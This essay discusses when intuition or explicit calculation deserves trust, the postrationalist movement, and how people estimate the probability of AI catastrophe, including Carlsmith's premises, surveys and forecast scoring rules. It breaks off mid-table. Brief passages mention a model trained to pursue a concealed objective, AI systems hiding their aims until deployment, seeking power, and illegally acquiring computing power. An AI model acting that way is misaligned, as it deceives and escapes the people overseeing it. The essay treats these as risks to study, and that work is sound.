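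Eliezer Yudkowsky also saw a place for warm feelings, and in 2009 he advised people to seek them separately from effective help. In a forum discussion of this advice, Brian Tomasik (2009) thought that donors who gave 95% to the causes with the highest expected value and 5% to help they could see firsthand would do nearly as much good as donors who gave everything to the first group.

The rule is harder to apply to AI. In the rescue example, the 90% probability is given, but someone has to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before multiplying it by the number of lives at stake. That estimate relies heavily on intuition, so the result does too.

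### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman later helped to work out when intuition is reliable, in a paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired experts' intuition as much as Kahneman distrusted it. Klein had studied fire commanders, who rarely compared options and usually recognised a situation and acted. One commander ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why, moments before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and the room above it had been too hot and too quiet.

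In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuitive judgments deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses can meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally can't, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore warned against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

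Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century doctor seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm his suspicion but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself.

Some work in AI safety nearly meets both conditions. People who try to make a language model break its rules learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and after thousands of attempts their sense of what will work next should be somewhat reliable. That intuition may soon become outdated, because developers replace models every few months. Engineers who supervise training runs also get fairly quick feedback on their hunches about what has gone wrong.

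Judging whether a model has a hidden aim is harder because normally nobody knows the answer, but researchers can create cases where they know it. In 2025, a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Repeating such exercises could train people's intuition, provided that aims that arise by accident resemble planted ones.

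Daily experience isn't enough by itself to make intuition reliable. In early 2025, the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but tasks with AI had taken 19% longer. They had used the tools constantly but never saw how long the same task would have taken without them. The figures apply to the tools of that time, but anyone who judges a technology by how it feels to use can make the same mistake.

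Judgments about whether advanced AI will destroy humanity fail both conditions. Nobody has seen the outcome even once, and AI systems keep changing. This counts equally against a strong feeling of doom and a strong feeling that everything will be fine. A calculation wouldn't necessarily do better, since there are no past outcomes to check it against either.

### Consulting the gut at CFAR

CFAR's workshops taught people to question their intuitions but also to consult them. Instructors used Kahneman's names for fast, automatic judgment (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2), and they treated System 1 as a source of information that System 2 had overlooked.

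A technique that CFAR named "murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law, uses what CFAR calls the inner simulator, the part of the mind that expects a glass to break when it falls off a table. The inner simulator responds better to concrete scenes than to abstract questions, so someone who plans to finish an essay by Friday imagines that it is Friday night and the essay isn't done, and notices how surprised they feel. If they aren't surprised, they ask what went wrong, change the plan to prevent it and imagine the failure again. They repeat this until failure would shock them. The technique closely resembles Klein's "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why.

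The philosopher and psychologist Eugene Gendlin developed Focusing. He thought psychotherapy worked best for clients who paused to find words for a vague bodily feeling about their situation, which he called a *felt sense*. A researcher uneasy about a project might try the word "boredom", notice that it doesn't fit, try "I don't believe the result", and feel something loosen. The exercise helps people discover what they already think. The loosening shows that the words match the feeling, but it can't show that the result is wrong.

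Someone who has missed many deadlines has had plenty of feedback on how long essays take, so their inner simulator is worth consulting about whether they will finish one by Friday. They can also imagine humanity's extinction in 2040 and notice how surprised they feel. That reaction will seem to come from the same place, but no experience has trained it. Carlsmith observed that his gut feelings had lagged behind what he already knew about AI, which is a good reason to consult both intuition and explicit reasoning and to investigate when they disagree.

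Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told The New Atlantis for its report *Rational Magic* that he had given up creativity and friendship for clear thinking until depression and illness left him unable to work. He came to regard intuition as "an incredibly powerful epistemic tool" that rationalists neglected because it sounded mystical. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee, told the magazine that the community called attraction to the mystical "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt, which can be a sign that the diet lacks something. On this view, a rationalist drawn to ritual should find out what they are lacking.

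### The Berkeley circle

*Postrationality* is a loose movement of people close to the rationalist community who gave intuition, practice and context a larger role than formal reasoning. The word was in use by 2014, when the blogger Darcey Riley defined it and credited others with inventing it. In Berkeley, the movement took shape around a reading group that Gordon Worley, Malcolm Ocean and others started after a conversation at a house party, around 2014 or 2015. Worley's account, given years later, is the main record of the group, and he says he is unsure of the dates.

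Its members had watched friends go through CFAR's training without getting noticeably better at achieving their goals. They decided that *integration* was missing, by which they meant making an idea part of how one lives instead of only reasoning it out. They met every two or three weeks and read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a sports manual that draws heavily on Zen, and *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theatre. They also read Chapman, a former AI researcher and practising Buddhist who writes the website Meaningness, and Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's blog, where similar ideas had developed outside the rationalist community.

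Postrationalists also spent a lot of time on the psychologist Robert Kegan, who described adult development as a series of stages. At his third stage, people take their values from those around them. At the fourth, they can reason within a system of their own, and at the fifth, they can step back from any one system and use several. Postrationalists tended to put rationalists at stage four and themselves at stage five.

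This made for bad arguments, because anyone who disagreed could be told they weren't mature enough to understand. Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017), a sympathetic introduction to Chapman's ideas, calls that reply obnoxious and the evidence for Kegan's theory unimpressive. Yudkowsky's warning against diagnosing an opponent's biases before refuting their factual errors also applies here.

### Chapman's case for meta-rationality

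Chapman gives several ordinary words special meanings, which Andy Matuschak explains in his notes on Chapman's book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*. *Reasonableness* is everyday good sense, or acting in ways that are likely to work in the situation at hand. *Rationality* means formal, explicit and systematic methods, such as logic, statistics or a written procedure. *Meta-rationality* is the skill of deciding how to use the other two in a particular context. Chapman criticizes "rationalism", the belief that formal methods work everywhere.

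The book's title comes from a question about whether there is any water in the fridge. For a thirsty person, the answer is no, though there is water in the cells of the eggplant. The right answer depends on why someone is asking, so more data wouldn't settle it. Similarly, we could count the few fine hairs near Alain's ears and still disagree about whether he is bald. Giving "Alain is bald" a probability of 0.8 would wrongly suggest that we lack information. Ngo's friend, who predicted extinction without deciding what would count as extinction, had the same problem.

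Chapman's larger complaint is that people must frame a problem before they can assign probabilities. In *Thinking about thinking* (2013), he writes that Bayesian methods start from a list of hypotheses and a decision about what counts as evidence. Making these choices takes more work than the arithmetic that follows.

His best example comes from a drug discovery project in the early 1990s. Many drugs work by fitting into a slot in a protein. The team knew how well some molecules fitted and wanted to predict how well untested ones would. Chemists usually described a molecule by its atoms and the bonds between them, but the fit depends mainly on the molecule's three-dimensional shape, which that description doesn't capture.

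Suppose a certain pattern of bonds occurs in 30% of the molecules that fit and 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the credence unchanged. That is correct, but nothing in the calculation suggests measuring shape instead. Another research group had tried shape, dividing space into small cubes and recording which ones the molecule filled. A grid fine enough to capture the shape had so many cubes that the statistical method fitted chance patterns in the data. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead chose a few fixed points around the molecule and measured the distance from each to the nearest part of its surface. Chapman reports that predictions improved dramatically. Statistics was used for the final step, after Jain had found the right things to measure.

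Solomonoff induction would have covered Jain's description from the start, but nobody can run it. Neural networks are a more practical answer to Chapman because they now learn useful descriptions directly from raw data. Chapman tried to build something similar with the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling around 1990. The success of neural networks weakens any claim that only people can frame a problem, although engineers still choose the data and decide what the network should predict.

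Chapman also points to programs he built with another AI researcher, Phil Agre, including one that played an arcade game. The programs handled random events and limited information without representing probabilities. They checked their surroundings for information as it was needed, which Chapman compares to a cook scrambling eggs by watching the pan, without a detailed plan. This counts against Bayes' rule as a universal procedure for handling uncertainty, but someone who regards it only as a standard could still ask how closely the programs' choices matched the best ones.

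### Does probability theory extend logic?

Jaynes described probability theory as an extension of logic. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman replies that it extends only propositional logic, the simplest kind. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but doesn't represent their internal structure. Predicate logic can express relationships between things, using phrases like "for every" and "there exists". Cox's theorem, on which Jaynes relied, concerns only propositional logic.

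Chapman illustrates the gap with a monster called Edward. We believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father, but a DNA test makes us 99% confident that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% confident that Harold is. We are also 99% confident that Arthur and Harold are different individuals. Chapman asks how this should change our belief in the general rule, and says that the answer lies outside probability theory.

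Probability theory can handle much of this example. Each of the three claims has a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than 3%. If all three are true, Edward has two fathers and the rule is wrong, so our credence in the rule can't exceed 3%. Anyone who had begun almost certain of the rule would have suspected a laboratory error, and would never have become 99% confident of both fathers. But Chapman is right that we need predicate logic to show that two different fathers contradict the rule.

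Replies to the essay divide in the same way. *Probability Does Extend Logic* (2016) argues that Chapman's objections concern notation and ambiguous English, and that he gives no problem where probability theory yields a demonstrably wrong answer. The statistician Kevin Van Horn (2017), in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, defended Jaynes but agreed that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic, which he had thought too obvious to mention. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to assign probabilities to statements containing "for every", and Garrabrant's logical induction also does this. But no one has found a general, practical way to combine probability theory with predicate logic.

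Chapman's objection is therefore a stronger argument against Jaynes's slogan than against using Bayes' rule. His other point in the essay, which matters more for AI risk, is that even a perfect combination of logic and probability wouldn't explain where the idea of a father came from, or how anyone thought of the rule in the first place. Ngo makes much the same complaint about theories of physics.

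### Replies from the rationalists

The most common reply is that LessWrong already held these views. *How can we stop talking past each other*, a post about the dispute, reports that Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run the site, don't think Chapman's criticism is aimed at LessWrong. A commenter there estimates that Yudkowsky had already made 90% of the same criticisms of older ideas of rationality. The Sequences do insist that "the map is not the territory", meaning that one shouldn't confuse a description with the world. Chapman has also said that by "rationalism" he usually means a much older philosophical tradition.

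*Thinking about thinking* (2013) says that discussions with LessWrong's members prompted it, and that the site sometimes presents Bayesian probability as the main tool of accurate thought. Postrationalists add that rationalists say the map is not the territory, but then use only one map. Some rationalists answer that rationality means using whatever works best, so any better method would count as rational. This definition makes rationality impossible to criticise, but it doesn't help anyone choose a method.

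A better rationalist objection to meta-rationality is that it offers no method for choosing among methods. Someone who picks a different system for each situation needs some way of picking, and that is another system. As one critic on LessWrong put it, a program that chooses between programs is still a program. A defender answered that people choose by experience and intuition when no procedure exists. That may be true, but it makes meta-rationality only as reliable as the intuition behind it. Mathematicians can trust their sense of which approach will work because they eventually find out whether the proof works, but someone choosing a way to think about superintelligence gets no such correction.

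Scott Alexander had made a related point in a discussion with Chapman, comparing reasoning with physics. People can judge by eye where a thrown object will land, and Archimedes could have concluded that physics needed only better-trained eyes. Formal physics was still worth developing, and it eventually took over tasks that people used to do by feel, including much of flying an aeroplane. Alexander hoped that the same might gradually happen with reasoning in general. Chapman answered that no tidy system for thinking exists, and that searching for one distracts people from collecting untidy rules that help. Neither can prove his view in advance, but Alexander's allows for both searching for a system and collecting untidy rules.

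A commenter in *David Chapman resisting or embracing meta rationality* complains that Chapman keeps saying what meta-rationality isn't and never shows it in action. The drug project does show it, since it clearly demonstrates reframing a problem. The complaint is fairer about Chapman's general account, because a reader would struggle to learn from it how to do what Jain did.

Worley soon regretted popularising the word "postrationality". He thinks people need to learn formal reasoning before they can go beyond it, but outsiders may not be able to tell someone who has done so from someone who never learned it, and the name helped the second kind of person pass for the first. Another early supporter complained that rationalists had founded the movement to fix their own project, but it had come to reject that project. The same supporter thought that rationalists had meanwhile absorbed many of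 the movement's early ideas, which left less to object to. The New Atlantis found the movement's later members on Twitter, interested in Tarot, ritual and meditation. A person familiar with the scene suggested as its motto Sarah Perry's remark that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring, which would be a poor rule for estimating the danger from AI.

### Evidence that either approach helps

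The best evidence for trusting calculation comes from routine predictions, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with a formula or fixed procedure. The formula did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in only a few. People could check these formulas against many known outcomes, so the result supports "shut up and multiply" only where good numbers are available.

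Kahneman found a use for intuition in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews of recruits. He had interviewers score six traits separately, using factual questions. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. This intuitive score, given after they had collected the facts, predicted soldiers' later performance about as well as the sum of the six ratings did.

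There is less evidence for CFAR's techniques. In a 2010 experiment, Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the result doesn't show that they went on to make better plans. Research on Focusing has mostly examined whether it helps people in therapy, which provides little evidence about whether their beliefs become more accurate. CFAR's survey of its alumni had no control group and found no clear improvement on its tests of reasoning.

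The only evidence for postrationality is personal accounts. Worley says that his average day used to be a three or four out of ten and is now a nine, though he never measured this at the time and gives Buddhist practice much of the credit. He also says, believably, that thinking harder about his anxiety and low self-esteem had made them worse. But someone can become much happier without becoming any better at judging what AI will do.

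## Putting numbers on AI catastrophe

People in AI safety often summarize their worries as one number, *P(doom)*, which is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time limits vary, so two people who both say 10% may be worried about different events. The number also doesn't show how a person arrived at it. Most people seem to rely on intuition, but a few have written out a calculation that others can check.

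### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) published the best-known calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. He then listed six claims that together lead to catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a credence assuming all the earlier ones are true.

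| By 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
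| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first credence on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. He put the second at 80% because he expected planning to help with many of the tasks people want done, though collections of narrow programs might do them instead. He found the third hard to judge. Engineers don't directly control or understand the objectives of a system trained by current methods, and a system might hide its aims until people start using it. But testing should expose many problems, and companies have good reasons not to release something that might act against them.

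If the first three claims are true, somebody is probably building dangerous systems that look worth using, so he put the fourth at 65%. He didn't go higher because he expected smaller accidents to come first and make people careful. He gave the fifth only 40% because people might well contain a disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

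The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises. Small changes to the credences change the product a lot, and few people can tell by introspection whether their credence in something is 40% or 50%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%, about eight times the 1.6% that results from subtracting ten points from all six. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also noticed that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

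In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He didn't specify in the note announcing this which premises had changed, but modest changes would be enough. Raising the two 40% credences to 60% gives 11.6%.

### Long chains and short ones

Yudkowsky thinks calculations of this form tend to give probabilities that are too low, and he calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them until the event looks very unlikely. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each and arrived at about 2%.

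A single surprise can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method can give far too low a number when success at one hurdle makes success at the next more likely. Suppose a candidate is either weak, with a 30% chance at each hurdle, or strong, with a 90% chance, and the odds are two to one that he is weak. His chance at each hurdle, taken on its own, is then 50%. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%, but his chance of clearing all six is about 18%, because each success makes it more likely that he is strong.

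Carlsmith's premises may be linked in the same way. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then people have failed to control them and have ignored smaller warnings. Those failures make it less likely that people will stop what comes next, but it is hard to take full account of this in a world where none of it has happened.

People are also reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a chain of five premises at most 59% and a chain of twenty at most 12%, so the estimate depends on how many premises they split the scenario into. The event may also happen even if one of the premises is false.

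Carlsmith lists all these problems himself. He replies that an argument with few premises has problems too, because it can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on. Some events do require many conditions, and showing that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. As he acknowledges, these tests are weak, because he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

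The fallacy can also favour pessimists. A pessimist could say that humanity survives only if six things go right, give each a generous 80% chance, and conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Multiplying the probabilities tends to lower the estimate for whichever outcome is described as a series of necessary steps.

### What surveys pick up

Most published figures come from surveys, whose respondents rarely explain how they reached their numbers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one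 way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The forecasters in Istanbul who judged an invasion of Poland made the same kind of error, and in both cases different people answered the two questions.

Only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the medians are too high for the field as a whole.

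In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and specialists spent several months trying to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Short-term accuracy gives little help in choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

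The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they gave examples of unlikely events with their odds, then asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

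The organisers changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so it isn't clear which mattered more. On a percentage scale, 1% can feel like almost nothing, while a list of very rare accidents can prompt people to give similarly low odds. Either way, neither median seems to reflect a belief these people held before they were asked. Specialists have thought about the subject for longer and may be harder to sway. The answers to Grace's two questions suggest that wording affects them too, but far less.

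### Reasons to state a number

One reason to state a number despite all this is that words are even less clear. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior official, asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Carlsmith gave numbers for the same reason. He thought calling the risk "significant" would tell readers less and make it harder for them to disagree with him.

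Open Philanthropy asked his reviewers for their own credences, and their overall estimates ranged from one in five million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). If both had written only that the danger deserved serious thought, readers could not have seen how far apart they were. Because the reviewers were responding to the same list of premises, readers can also look for the premises on which they disagree.

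Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the broader case in *Bayesian Mindset*, by which he means trying to make decisions as if from probabilities and values alone. He recommends first restating an opinion as a prediction about something observable, so "this law would be a disaster" might become "this law will cause a recession within two years". The next steps are to give the prediction a probability and decide how much the outcome matters. If people did this in politics, he thinks, they could tell whether they disagreed about what a law would do or about what they wanted, and they could later check whose predictions had been better.

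To find a credence, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. He wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, and he wouldn't sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%. Research can narrow that range. This method works badly for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. One can instead ask whether extinction seems more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 5 red balls and 95 white ones.

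Probability estimates also help with decisions. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe would. For someone whose P(doom) is 5%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 2.5% of the catastrophe's cost, so it is worth adopting. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.19%, which is less than the measure costs. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk, which P(doom) doesn't include.

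Karnofsky doesn't recommend the full procedure for most decisions. He thinks it suits important choices about helping other people, where ordinary rules of thumb give little guidance. He finds putting values on very different outcomes the least practical part. A reply on the EA Forum makes a point like Chapman's about framing a problem first. It says that someone who doesn't know the rules of poker should ask about the game before estimating anyone's hand. Carlsmith spent most of his report working out how AI could go wrong and gave his numbers at the end.

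A person could also state a range instead of a single number. The philosopher Adam Elga argues against this with the example of a stranger who pulls unrelated objects out of a bag, including a tube of toothpaste and a live jellyfish. You may put the probability that the next object is toothpaste anywhere from 10% to 80%. Someone then offers you a bet that loses $10 if it is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't, followed by a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Each bet looks bad at one end of your range, so you seem free to refuse both, even though together they pay $5 either way. Defenders of ranges answer that you can notice this and accept both bets. For AI risk, a range at least shows readers that the estimate is imprecise, which a bare 5% does not.

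### Numbers without a method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to their use as an academic exercise or as help with private decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecast can provide that justification only if there is good reason to believe it.

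An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could be based on past experience, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. People have tried to do this by looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory could also support a probability estimate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying civilisation, but astronomers know how often small asteroids hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to destroy civilisation. Theories about AI are much less reliable. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right,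 this doesn't tell us whether people could control it.

That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament's forecasters mostly explained their answers with speculation that anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think good records on other questions make these forecasts more credible, because those questions were too different and scoring rules barely penalize people who overestimate very small risks. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

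One reply is that people can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event if they understand what would cause it. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could see a moon-sized rock approaching and know what it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for asteroids, so the dispute is about how well anyone understands AI. Nobody understands it well enough to defend an estimate of 5% over one of 3%. But the lack of a precise method doesn't settle whether people know enough to rule out one in five million, or 99%.

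Another reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgment. A government that leaves AI alone because the estimates are unreliable is treating the risk as small enough to accept, and it has no better evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and many people would apply it differently to dangers imposed on bystanders without their consent. There is some common ground, since a cheap measure such as requiring companies to report serious accidents could be worth having at almost any of these probabilities.

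Their criticism also applies to low numbers. If no method supports an estimate of 3%, none supports 0.38% either, and quoting the superforecasters to show that AI is fairly safe is the same mistake as quoting the specialists to show that it is dangerous.

### Is 1% a modest guess?

Some people try to avoid the problem by claiming very little. They concede that they can't prove the danger, but say that its probability is surely at least 1%, and that a 1% chance of losing everything is enough to act on. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". His main target is longtermism, the view that affecting the very distant future is among the most important things people can do, but his targets also include the claim that AI poses a serious near-term threat to humanity that people can do something about.

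Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures every living thing for a very long time. Nobody gives this scenario a 1% probability. If someone gave 1% to every such story, the total would soon exceed 100%, which is impossible because most of these countless stories exclude one another. A detailed claim about the distant future should therefore start with a tiny probability, to be raised only when arguments support it.

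His main example is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that the risk of extinction is very high now but will soon fall and stay extremely low for perhaps a million years. Longtermists often need this hypothesis because saving humanity today achieves much less if something else is likely to destroy it next century. But it combines several strong claims, each of which could be false. Using the gambit repeatedly also multiplies small probabilities together. If someone defends three independent assumptions by giving each a 1% chance, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

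The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the evidence for the time of perils inconclusive, as if that were enough to dismiss it. Yetter-Chappell was pointing out that an unlikely hypothesis can still dominate a decision. He also finds the time of perils far more credible than the tyranny of Carol, and he doesn't accept that people who share Thorstad's priors are justified by default while everyone else has to argue for theirs.

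Yetter-Chappell is right about expected value, and Thorstad is right that the probabilities have to come from somewhere other than the calculation. Thorstad's criticism has little force against Carlsmith, who published his reasons for every premise so that others could challenge them. It has more force against the casual remark that AI risk "must be at least 1%". The college graduates whose estimates went from 5% to 1 in 15 million show that a figure may mean little if someone picks it because it sounds small.

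### Could perfect reasoners agree?

A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2026 that the difficulty would remain even for ideal Bayesians with unlimited computing power. The contributor calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same answer after updating on the evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical, because observations keep correcting bad initial estimates. The contributor claims that neither P(doom) nor the probability that AI will bring about a utopia is canonical.

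Priors in Solomonoff induction depend on the programming language used to encode theories. Suppose that pessimistic theories are 10 bits shorter than optimistic ones in one reasoner's language and 10 bits longer in another's. The first reasoner starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pessimistic theories, and the second starts with the same odds against them. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% under the pessimistic theories and 1% under the optimistic ones, the first reasoner's P(doom) is about 90% and the second's is about 1%.

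Evidence would normally bring the two reasoners' estimates closer together, but if both groups of theories predict the same events right up to the catastrophe, each uneventful year has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes either estimate. Some evidence may even move the estimates further apart. When a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one reasoner may see it as able to break out of anything and the other as a tool for fixing the flaws.

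Many writers define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is permanent, since people might recover later. Two people who each replace this definition with one they can check may therefore estimate the probabilities of different events.

A commenter objected that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics bears on the question, and that an ideal reasoner could learn an enormous amount from it. The essayist replied that even a lot of evidence is useless if every theory predicts it equally well. That is true, but the essay assumes that the evidence about AI is like this, and Carlsmith's premises suggest that it often isn't. In 2021 he gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build AI systems that plan and act. Companies now compete to sell such systems, which people who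 expected only narrow tools would not have predicted. Someone who now regards Carlsmith's first two premises as certain, and keeps his credences for the other four, would multiply those to get 9.9%.

Evidence of this kind can't settle the last steps, where people disagree about whether humans would regain control after a serious failure. For these steps, the essay recommends that opponents agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their credences. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power without human help. If they can't agree on what such an event would mean, they have at least identified what they disagree about.

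## Calibration and the scoring of forecasts

People can check forecasts about elections, wars and new software, but nobody can check a P(doom) in time for the answer to be useful. The rationalist community hoped that scoring the checkable forecasts would make its members better forecasters and show whose judgment to trust on larger questions. Whether scores can show whom to trust on those questions depends partly on the mathematics of scoring.

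### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain on the same ten days, and it rains on five of them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with rain | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on ten days | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 80% on five days, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 60% on five days, 40% on five | 5 of 5, 0 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

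Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since it rained as often as they said it would. But Ann's forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. She lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Cara discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because when she says 60% it always rains.

Cara could fix her calibration just by making bolder forecasts, without learning more about the weather, but Ann would have to learn to tell wet days from dry ones to improve. A record of good calibration can therefore look more impressive than it is, and anyone can improve theirs by adding forecasts of coin tosses at 50%.

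The scores in the table reflect both abilities, and lower is better. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his in 1950. If f is the forecast, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

When Ben says 80% and it rains, he scores 0.04, and when it stays dry he scores 0.64. Over the ten days he gets eight scores of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which average 0.16. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score. Scores from different contests may therefore not be on the same scale.

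Cara ties with Ben because her better discrimination makes up for her worse calibration. Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to separate the two:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency of rain after that forecast. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and is 0.25 when it rains half the time. The score is calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty, so Ben's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 and Cara's is 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16.

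The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Ben scores 0.22 on a day he gets right and 1.61 on a day he gets wrong. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens has an infinitely bad score, however good the rest of their record. The score is directly linked to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the results favour one forecaster's probabilities over the other's.

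Both are proper scoring rules, so they reward honesty. If someone's credence is p but they state q, their expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what they state, and it is smallest when q equals p. Penalising the plain error instead of its square would encourage exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of rain would expect an error of 0.42 if they said 70%, but only 0.30 if they said 100%.

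### Why small probabilities are hard to score

These scores can barely separate someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance from someone who gives it 0.01%.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
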